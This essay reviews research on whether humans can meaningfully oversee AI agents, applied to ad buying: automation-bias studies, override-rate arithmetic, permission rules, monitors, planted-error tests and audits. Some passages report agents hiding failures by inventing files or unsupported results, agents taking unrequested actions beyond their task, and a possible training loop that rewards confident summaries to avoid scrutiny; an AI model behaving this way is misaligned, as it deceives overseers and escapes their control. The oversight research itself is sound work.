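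The agent has also selected the evidence. The buyer can confirm every figure in the DSP's dashboard and still not learn about the letter. Checking the figures takes some effort, but it could not have led the buyer to refuse, so the approval is still a rubber stamp. Brinsa says an approver needs the proposed change, its expected effect and enough detail to push back, and the agent's summary seems to supply all three. He also describes a setup at WPP Media in which one agent builds campaigns, a second handles governance, and a person who understands the objectives gives final approval. A second agent working from the same data would probably accept the budget move too, which would make the proposal look safer than it is.

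The buyer can approve with one click, but refusing would mean finding out which applicants received the letter, explaining the objection and proposing another split, all because of a suspicion that might be wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Fear of blame also gives the buyer a reason to approve. If the move to television fails, the buyer can blame the agent's forecast. But if the buyer refuses and television would have done better, the lost applications look like the buyer's mistake. The company can point to the buyer's approval whenever a client complains, even if the buyer never had the data to check the forecast.

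### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice and compare doctors' answers with a known diagnosis. This lets them test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

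| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The radiologists also never rated the same images without a suggestion, so harder images may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

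A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), compares the same people's performance with and without AI. Ten mammogram readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart. They worked alone the first time and used a commercial AI product the second. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the software.

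So *q*, the reviewer's chance of correcting an error, fell in the cases where the software was wrong. If a review costs almost nothing, a fall in *q* from 0.71 to 0.39 reduces the review's value by 45%.

The software did less damage when it wrongly marked healthy tissue. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those cases when working alone and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of ten readers marked a suspicious area alone but only two did with the software. The software had marked three areas, but none scored above 35 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers. For ad approvals, this suggests that a missing warning can be more dangerous than a mistaken one, because the buyer has nothing to question when a governance agent finds no problem.

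The study was a small pilot, and every reader worked without the software first, so something other than the software could have affected the second round. AI can also improve doctors' performance. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a study published a week later in the same journal, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of specialists.

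Taib's readers typically spent about half a minute on a case. Doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six written cases, so they are a better comparison for a buyer with few requests. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the rest could consult a version with errors planted in three of the six cases. In both groups, about 70% of the doctors used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

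The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second figure includes cases with sound recommendations and cases with flawed ones. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Training didn't make these doctors immune to flawed advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test that.

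The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. None of these figures can be used as an estimate for media buyers. The experiments also contained far more errors than a useful agent should make, so someone approving mostly good proposals could do worse than the participants did because of the low-prevalence effect.

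### Advice known to be discriminatory

An ad agent can also recommend something effective but unfair, such as showing a job vacancy mainly to men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight stops unfair recommendations in hiring and lending. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

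Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. About a third chose alone. Another third received advice from software that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from software that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

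The professionals followed the software's advice in about 55% of choices, whether it was fair or discriminatory. Agreement by chance would be 50%, so the software's influence was weak, but it still changed who was successful. People working without the software tended to favour women. Those using the fair software showed no gender preference, while those using the discriminatory software favoured men.

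The researchers call this algorithm aversion, meaning that people reject useful advice because it comes from software. Professionals who depart from 45% of recommendations don't appear to be rubber-stamping them, but their independence didn't protect the applicants because they rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice. The researchers conclude that people overrode the software partly to suit their own preferences, although those preferences influenced people with the software no more than people without it.

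The pay scheme gave most participants an incentive to defer, because they would have earned more by following either program every time. A buyer judged on cost per application has a similar incentive, since refusing a discriminatory audience setting can make the campaign look worse. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

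### People and AI agents making ads

No published experiment appears to have tested how many planted errors media buyers catch in a buying agent's proposals. The closest large experiment in advertising studied making ads rather than buying ad space. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only the person could submit an ad.

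That rule put a human in the loop in the strict sense. People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work than people with a human partner. They also submitted 50% more ads each. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text higher and their images lower than those of the human-only teams, and the human-AI teams' ads were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

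The experiment shows that people readily delegate writing to an agent, but it doesn't measure how well they check the result. Fewer edits could mean that the agent's text needed no changes or that people submitted it without reading it closely. Ju and Aral didn't plant a false claim for people to catch. They also offered $100 prizes based on the number and quality of ads, so checking one ad left less time to make others.

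Before running the ads, the researchers removed eight of more than 11,000 because they might have broken content rules, for example by including violence or drugs. The number of these ads from each kind of team would be a rough measure of how well people screened their partner's work, but eight are too few for a useful comparison.

### Can oversight make a flawed system look safe?

If approvers often miss errors, a promise of human approval may do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such a promise can make a flawed system easier to adopt. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of public-sector software, then compared what they expect of people with research on what people can do.

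Green's argument has the most evidence behind it where he compares what policies expect of human overseers with how people perform. In London, police overseeing a live face recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. By contrast, judges in several parts of the US often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant, usually with worse results. Other studies found that explaining a recommendation could make people trust it more even when it was wrong. Some policies require only that decisions not be solely automated, and others require "meaningful" oversight, but Green finds little evidence that people can reliably provide either protection.

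Green infers his second claim from the first: officials adopt tools they have doubts about because a person will check the output, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. This lets the leaders who chose the tool and the vendor who built it escape responsibility. His main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept discretion over sentences. The court had serious concerns about the tool but relied on human judgement to justify its use. But a survey of policy documents can't show how often agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected.

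The argument partly applies to advertising. A client might accept an untested buying agent because the agency promises that a person will approve every budget change. But clients who lose money can move to another agency, so the agency has a reason to fix the problem. People who see a misleading ad have no such power over the companies that approved it.

Green also argues that if a system needs many overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for repeated errors. If the agent always credits television with other channels' applications, the credit union should correct the measurement instead of asking a buyer to catch the same mistake every week. The advice is less helpful for one-off events like the members' letter, because even a good system can occasionally need an override from someone who knows what happened.

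### Does overseeing an agent wear away skill?

An override depends on someone who can recognise a bad proposal. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that using agents erodes that ability, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

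The paper draws its evidence from other people's studies, including research on skill loss after prolonged use of automation and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Another study found that experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite tests in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or reporting unsupported results, which would make even a skilled reviewer's job harder.

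The paper's slogan is an inference from those studies. Someone who writes an essay with AI isn't overseeing an agent, and a programmer's shortcut may reflect time pressure rather than lost skill. A proper test would follow the same approvers for months and measure how many errors they could still find. The radiology results support one part of the argument, that skill matters for oversight, because the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions. They don't show that working with AI reduces that skill.

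In media buying, the risk may be greater for newcomers than for veterans. A buyer who has planned television campaigns for ten years may notice that $75 per application is suspiciously cheap. A junior buyer who has only approved an agent's plans has no benchmark and may never acquire one. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about people learning a task with AI.

The paper also describes what it calls a "potential" feedback loop. Suppose a developer counts each approval as a success when training the next version of an ad agent. Buyers approve short, confident summaries quickly but ask questions when a summary mentions doubts. Training then favours summaries without doubts, and buyers examine them even less. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive the buyer, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a working product.

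The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Media buyers eventually see campaign results and can learn from them if they reveal the agent's mistakes. In the letter example, buyers wouldn't see the mistake because the reports would keep crediting television.

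### What a low override rate can mean

A high approval rate may just mean that the software is usually right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so on these cases a physician who copied its answers without reading them would on average have done better than colleagues who used their own judgement.

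People can have a major advantage over software when they know things it doesn't, but the experiments with written cases and job applicants gave both much the same information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their software to facts that the professionals could also see. In a real campaign, the buyer may know more than the agent, as with the members' letter. Participants in the hiring and lending study believed they added value by judging an applicant's specific situation, though the experiment gave them little chance to prove it. Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation cited by Green found that staff overrode many errors made by child welfare screening software. Green treats this as an exception to the general pattern.

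People don't always copy AI in ordinary work either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations, where researchers couldn't reliably tell notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. They see this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if doctors ignored the chatbot, or if they copied assessments that matched what they would have written anyway.

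Some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement with software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. The arithmetic shows why the rate can't settle the matter. If *p* is the chance that a proposal is wrong, *q* the chance that the buyer refuses a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the buyer refuses a sound one, then

$$\text{override rate} = pq + (1-p)f$$

The override rate counts both useful and mistaken refusals, so very different buyers can have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong, and three buyers each refuse 100 of the 1,000.

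| Buyer | Wrong proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Wrong proposals approved | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the campaign well | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Refuses at random | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Protects a favourite channel | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

An override rate of zero is also hard to interpret. If only one proposal in 500 is wrong, a buyer who catches every error still has an 82% chance of finding nothing to refuse among 100 proposals. That buyer's record would look the same as the record of someone who approves every request without opening it. A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the buyer has lost the skill to challenge it.

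The override rate also counts every refusal equally. Suppose a buyer reviewing 100 proposals remembers the letter and refuses only the $15,000 move. This prevents the credit union from losing 50 applications, but the buyer's override rate is just 1%. Another buyer could approve that move, refuse ten harmless $50 bid changes instead, and have a rate of 10% without saving any applications.

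## Which design changes keep attention on high-impact cases, and how can a team check?

Most proposed remedies change one term in the formula for the value of a review, *pqL* − *c*. They make an error less likely (*p*), make the reviewer more likely to correct it (*q*), limit the possible loss (*L*), or reduce the cost of reviewing (*c*). None of the experiments behind them involved media buyers.

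| Change | What it mainly affects | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard caps | Limits the loss | Experiments on similar controls for AI agents | Blocks some sound actions |
| Small, reversible launches | Limits the loss | Recommended only | A slower start and little early data |
| Approving a plan once | Reduces review time | Usage data, plus an experiment on advance rules that is discouraging | Approval comes before some problems appear |
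| Fewer, tiered alerts | Reduces review time, may improve correction | Conflicting hospital data and one content-review pilot | More misses |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Improves correction | Experiments in teaching and law | Reviewer time |
| Rotation and breaks | Improves correction | Recommended, while studies of fatigue conflict | Lost knowledge of the campaign |
| A second AI checker | Makes errors less likely | Tests of how often AI models share errors | False reassurance |

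*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence*, a review of AI for investigators, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field.

This 2026 review found only one piece of directly relevant evidence, a test in which ten experts accepted fake threat reports as often as real ones.

### Limits that need no attention

A hard cap limits the loss even when nobody is watching. The closest controlled test of firm limits is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

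The first group approved or refused every action. The second group did so only for the ten actions that an AI reviewer hadn't already allowed. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

In the third group, "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 unrequested actions they applied to. "Ask" rules sent 199 such actions to the participants, who approved two-thirds of them. But only 16 of the participants' 140 rules were "never" rules, while 114 were "ask" rules. The group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every action one by one.

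A company that offers spending caps still needs someone to set them at a useful level. During Meta's 2023 overspending fault, some advertisers had daily caps up to 20 times what they meant to spend.

A platform can enforce a spending cap by adding up the spending, but to enforce a ban on a type of action, it needs labels that identify which actions are of that type. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to label software tools by what they could do. A simulated "never" rule based on these labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

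An automatic block can also follow information through several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. If the credit union's agent copied part of the membership list into "report.csv", such a monitor could still connect the file with the list. The monitor in the paper detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

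A small launch limits the loss from a mistake by delaying most of the spending. If the credit union's $200,000 campaign starts in the wrong region at full budget, two days of ads cost about $14,000. At $500 a day, the same two days cost $1,000, and the buyer can correct the region before increasing the budget.

A $1,000 launch provides little evidence, though. At $100 per application, it produces about ten applications, which would be unsurprising whether the true cost per application was $75 or $150. A small launch is therefore good for finding wrong settings but poor for judging performance. It also does nothing about a $300 fraud, which is already below $1,000.

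Support for this approach consists of recommendations. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises that agents should take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify a person of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before taking any others. It also recommends a safe default for when no reviewer responds, which for an ad campaign could mean leaving the budget unchanged. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

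### Fewer requests with better information

Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of whole plans but only a few per cent of individual prompts, so asking for a single approval of the plan looks attractive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a coding agent, Devin, that adds a second checkpoint when the code is ready. A media buyer could similarly approve the plan and then the finished draft in the DSP. The second check would give the buyer a chance to catch gaps in the brief that become apparent only during setup.

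*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists plan review among the tools for overseeing agents. But Yan's results are a reason to be cautious about deciding in advance. People who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions that still reached them, while those who decided everything themselves approved 40%. Setting rules may have made the later requests feel safe, but the study can't establish that, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. A buyer with an approved plan might make the same mistake and accept any request that seems to fit it.

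A plan also doesn't always prevent unwanted work. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked.

The usual recommendation for alerts is to send fewer and rank them by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports an analysis by Paterno and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug warnings where the system ranked them and 34% where it didn't. The difference is large, but it comes from a comparison of hospitals, not a randomised trial. The 100% rate may also mean that clinicians had no practical way to override those warnings, in which case the system was enforcing a limit rather than improving their attention.

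Labeling alerts as severe did little to stop doctors from overriding them at one large teaching hospital. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category and found that doctors overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the alerts. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so most of the alerts were probably unnecessary. Correcting the rule for that combination could have removed about 19,000 alerts, which would have helped far more than asking doctors to concentrate.

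Tiers also require agreement about what is severe. An expert panel in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* supported ranking by severity, but there was no consensus in the literature on how many levels to use. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 actions by coding agents as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Media buyers might disagree as much about which budget changes belong in the top tier.

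Software can shorten a queue by removing clearly harmless cases. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, using a Google review queue that covered more than 20 content policies. A language model could settle 41.5% of the queue while identifying 95.1% of the violations. Applied to the earlier queue of 5,085 cases, those rates would remove about 2,110 cases and miss four or five of the 90 harmful errors. The models tested are now old, so a current one might do better.

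Yet a shorter queue doesn't guarantee more careful decisions. Yan's second group saw 10 requests instead of 18, and seven of them were unrequested actions. The group still approved 46% of these actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 requests did. The task took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop, and a shorter queue might help more over a full working day.

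The content of each request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information they needed to judge the action's effect.

Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. A conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The most detailed version showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. For example, it showed that a file about to go to an auditor contained raw invoice rows, although the user had allowed only totals.

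People approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24% with the detailed one. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from adding information. When people saw the same facts in a plain chronological log, they approved 33% of unsafe requests, and the difference between 33% and 24% could have been due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a typical ad buyer.

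### Making it easier to disagree

In the members' letter example, the buyer started from the agent's proposal and never asked what had been unusual about the previous week. A remedy is to have the buyer write down a budget split before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment, partly because it leaves a record the company can examine later.

A randomised experiment with trainee teachers supports having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the AI was wrong, those who had decided first were more accurate and less likely to copy its recommendation. The benefit appeared mainly with misleading advice, so this step suits high-impact cases, where one bad recommendation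 can do a lot of damage, but the extra work usually changes nothing.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found a similar pattern in two experiments with legal cases. People's verdicts fitted the testimony better when given before wrong AI advice than after it. This is weaker support for the remedy because it compares judgements made before and after the advice. A buyer can still write down a sound budget split and then abandon it after seeing the agent's confident forecast.

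Writing an independent answer for every bid change would take too long. A team could require one only for the few decisions that commit a large share of the budget, and ask the buyer to explain any difference between that answer and the agent's proposal.

Rotation and breaks have less direct support. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that experts' performance mostly improved as they worked through screening mammograms. Mammograms, like ads, are more varied than a radar display and stay on the screen, so rotating ad reviewers every half hour may not help.

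Rotation can even remove useful knowledge, since a buyer who joins the credit union's campaign on Wednesday may not know about last week's letter. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. That could preserve skill without moving them to unfamiliar clients, though it uses up some of the time automation was meant to save.

### When a second AI shares the error

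A second AI checker is cheap and never gets bored. Its value depends on whether it can catch the errors that the first system makes. If *A* is the first system and *B* the second, the chance that both miss a problem is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad proposals. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of bad proposals get past both. But if the second check misses 60% of those the first misses, 6% get past both, so the second check is much less useful than its 90% detection rate suggests.

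AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Using a more accurate AI checker may therefore add less protection than its accuracy score suggests.

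*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes 21 investment agents that review one another's work, recommends mixing models from different developers and adding programs that don't use a language model. For the credit union, a short program could check that the budget adds up and that every region is on an approved list. Neither approach would reveal the members' letter, which isn't in the campaign data.

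Thomas and colleagues propose using disagreement between a person and an AI as a trigger. If a reviewer clears an ad that the model classifies with high confidence as breaking the rules, a second person looks at it. This adds human attention where the first reviewer may be wrong, but it still misses errors that the reviewer and the model both make.

### Tying an approval to what the reviewer saw

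Even a careful approval loses its value if the content changes afterwards. For example, a compliance officer could approve a car loan ad offering 5.9% on Monday, and an agent could change the headline to 4.9% on Tuesday. If the log records only "approved", the new ad would look approved too.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the Monday approval would not cover the Tuesday ad. The system first fixes which version of the company's approval policy applies. The reviewer then sees a saved bundle of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the action. The system adds that decision to a permanent record with a hash (a short code that changes if the content does).

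A separate program holds the only password that can publish the ad. Before using it, the program checks four conditions:

- The workflow went through the required kind of approval, such as a compliance check for loan ads.
- The decision belongs to the policy version and set of past records fixed at the start.
- The content matches exactly what the reviewer approved, including any edits.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets the policy's conditions.

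If one fails, the ad doesn't run. Like any approval gate, the design doesn't work if the agent has its own login to the ad account.

Recorded decisions can also reduce the number of later reviews. The system may reuse an approval if the policy is the same, the relevant context matches and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. It writes a new record that links to the original decision. The credit union could then place an identical ad in a second part of the campaign without another review.

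Teams need to define "the same context" carefully. If the system compares the ad's text but not the credit union's current loan rate, it could reuse an approval after a rate increase has made the ad misleading.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea on 271,035 records of past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. They calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped, first by reusing exact matches and then by adding automatic rules for supposedly low-risk cases. Writing suggestions had no such rule. The last column covers reuse and rules together.

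| Type of decision | Records | Reviews skipped by reuse | Reviews skipped with rules added | Skipped cases that disagreed with the recorded human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% | About 38% |

Reuse saved almost no work on code because exact matches were rare. It may also save little on budget decisions, since the figures behind them change daily. It could save more for an advertiser that runs the same ad in many places.

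The translation rule did badly. It skipped short passages that had passed checks on terminology and structure, but human editors had changed about 63% of the passages it added to the skipped group. Storing the reason for each decision made it possible to trace the extra disagreement to that rule.

Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that disagreement is not the same as error. An editor may smooth the wording of a correct translation, which counts as a disagreement, or accept a mistranslation, which counts as an agreement. Jarmak (2026) illustrates the problem in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with two graders who pass everything and therefore agree 100% of the time, even if half the work is bad.

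The evaluation also included 999 artificial workflows, and the software accepted every sound one and rejected every one with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. But the researchers haven't compared the design with an approval system in daily use, and their public data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority. The design can show that someone approved a specific ad under a specific policy, but not whether the approval was wise.

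### What agencies' audit logs can reveal

Agencies were testing simpler records in 2026. Rise has used PubMatic's log since June, mainly to see when an agent drifts outside its set limits. Digiday reports that the log also records how each change was made, for example through the user interface. Another agency, Dept, is developing decision logs and quality-control reports that staff can read easily. Brainlabs tracks how its teams develop and use agents.

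Klaudia Smykowska of Rise says she can ask why a change happened and what reasoning led from the brief to the decision. That is convenient, but an agent's explanation may not match what it did, so a time-stamped record of a budget change is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation written afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw record of actions.

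Some of the monitoring concerns the cost of AI rather than the quality of ad decisions. Staff at Dept have used 1.5 million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) in a day. PMG sets daily limits, and its consulting and strategy director, Dillon Larberg, told Digiday that these provide "a human in the loop moment" to meet with users. Such a meeting may save money on software, but it doesn't necessarily involve checking any ad purchases.

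To test an escalation rule, a team needs a log that includes decisions the software made alone, because any cases the rule missed will be among them. For each case, the log should record the proposed action, the amount at stake, any trigger that fired and, if a person reviewed it, their decision and the time they spent on it. The team can add the outcome once it is known.

### Capture rate and yield

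As a formula, the capture rate is:

$$\text{capture rate} = \frac{H_e}{H_e + H_u}$$

*H*ₑ is the preventable harm in escalated cases, and *H*ᵤ is the preventable harm in unescalated ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, the rule escalated 90 of the 100 harmful errors. If each error would cost $1,000, the capture rate is 90%. If the ten missed errors would instead cost $50,000 each, the rate falls to 15%, because the rule captured only $90,000 of the $590,000 in preventable harm.

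Capture rate measures the rule, since a case counts as soon as it reaches a reviewer. Yield per review hour also depends on what the reviewer does:

$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{harm prevented} - \text{harm caused by wrongful refusals}}{\text{review hours}}$$

Suppose reviewers correct 72 of the 90 escalated errors, each of which would cause $1,000 of harm, and refuse nothing wrongly. They prevent $72,000 of harm in 170 hours, or about $424 an hour.

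Yield and capture rate are useful together because either can mislead on its own. A team could raise its yield by reviewing almost nothing. One two-minute check that prevents a $10,000 loss has a yield of $300,000 an hour, even if every other error goes through. Sending every case to a person would raise the capture rate to 100%.

Yield also falls when the software improves, because less harm is left to prevent. A team therefore can't tell from a lower yield whether its reviewers have become less careful. To find out, it needs to test them with errors whose number and type it already knows.

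### Planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that a team inserts to see whether anyone catches it. The experiment that placed dangerous commands in front of Claude Code's testers used this method. An ad team could insert a wrong region, a false interest rate or an audience that excludes older people. The team would need a separate block to stop the test ad from running if a reviewer approved it.

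A team can test both the escalation rule and the reviewers by planting errors among the ad proposals before applying the rule. Errors placed directly in the review queue test only the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI companies' own research, similarly proposes spreading planted flaws across all agent activity and counting those that neither AI monitors nor people identify. If the team plants 100 errors, the rule escalates 90, and reviewers correct 72, the system misses 28. Of those, the rule failed to escalate 10 and reviewers failed to correct 18.

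Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. A drop from 75% one month to 70% the next would be very little evidence that reviewers were catching fewer errors.

A team can compare two approval screens by showing the same errors to the reviewers using each one. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) similarly gave every reviewer the same AI-written research paper, into which an AI model had inserted 36 errors. Any differences between groups therefore couldn't be due to the errors they were given.

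Planted errors might also reduce the low-prevalence effect, which *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes as a problem in baggage screening. But making half of the queue harmful would require adding 4,905 planted errors to the existing 5,085 cases, which would nearly double the work. Adding 50 would be enough for a test, but it would only raise the harmful share from 1.8% to 2.7%, which probably wouldn't change attention noticeably.

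Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, rotated or retrained. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to work towards a good score instead of careful review. If a bonus depends on spotting tests, reviewers will look for whatever makes tests recognisable. Reporting results for the whole team and changing the planted errors often would reduce both problems.

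### Random audits of cases nobody reviewed

Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. To find others, a team has to examine a random sample of the decisions that the rule did not escalate.

A clean sample doesn't prove that there were no misses. If a share *r* of the decisions are harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is about (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

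$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if an audit of 300 cases finds no harmful error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The example had 94,915 unescalated decisions, so a clean audit is consistent with up to about 950 misses, although the true number is 10. About 97% of such audits would find no harmful error.

The 1% upper bound is valid only if auditors notice every harmful error in the sample. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to 1.25%. Auditors therefore need more time and better information than ordinary reviewers. They may also need to wait for sales figures before judging budget decisions.

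Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires reviewing about 30,000 cases and finding no misses. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. With 10 misses among the 94,915 decisions, a sample that large would contain about three on average, so it would probably include at least one.

A better plan is to oversample the cases where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose 4,915 of the unescalated decisions are high-stakes, such as those about loan ads and new advertisers, and contain eight of the ten misses. The other 90,000 are routine. A simple random audit of 1,000 decisions has about a 10% chance of finding any miss. Auditing 800 high-stakes decisions and 200 routine ones raises the chance to about 76% for the same 33 hours of work.

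The team then has to reweight the results, as Jarmak also notes for such samples. Each audited high-stakes decision represents about six high-stakes decisions (4,915/800), while each audited routine decision represents 450 routine ones. If the audit finds one high-stakes miss and no routine misses, the estimate is about six misses in total, whereas treating the 1,000 cases as an ordinary random sample would give about 95.

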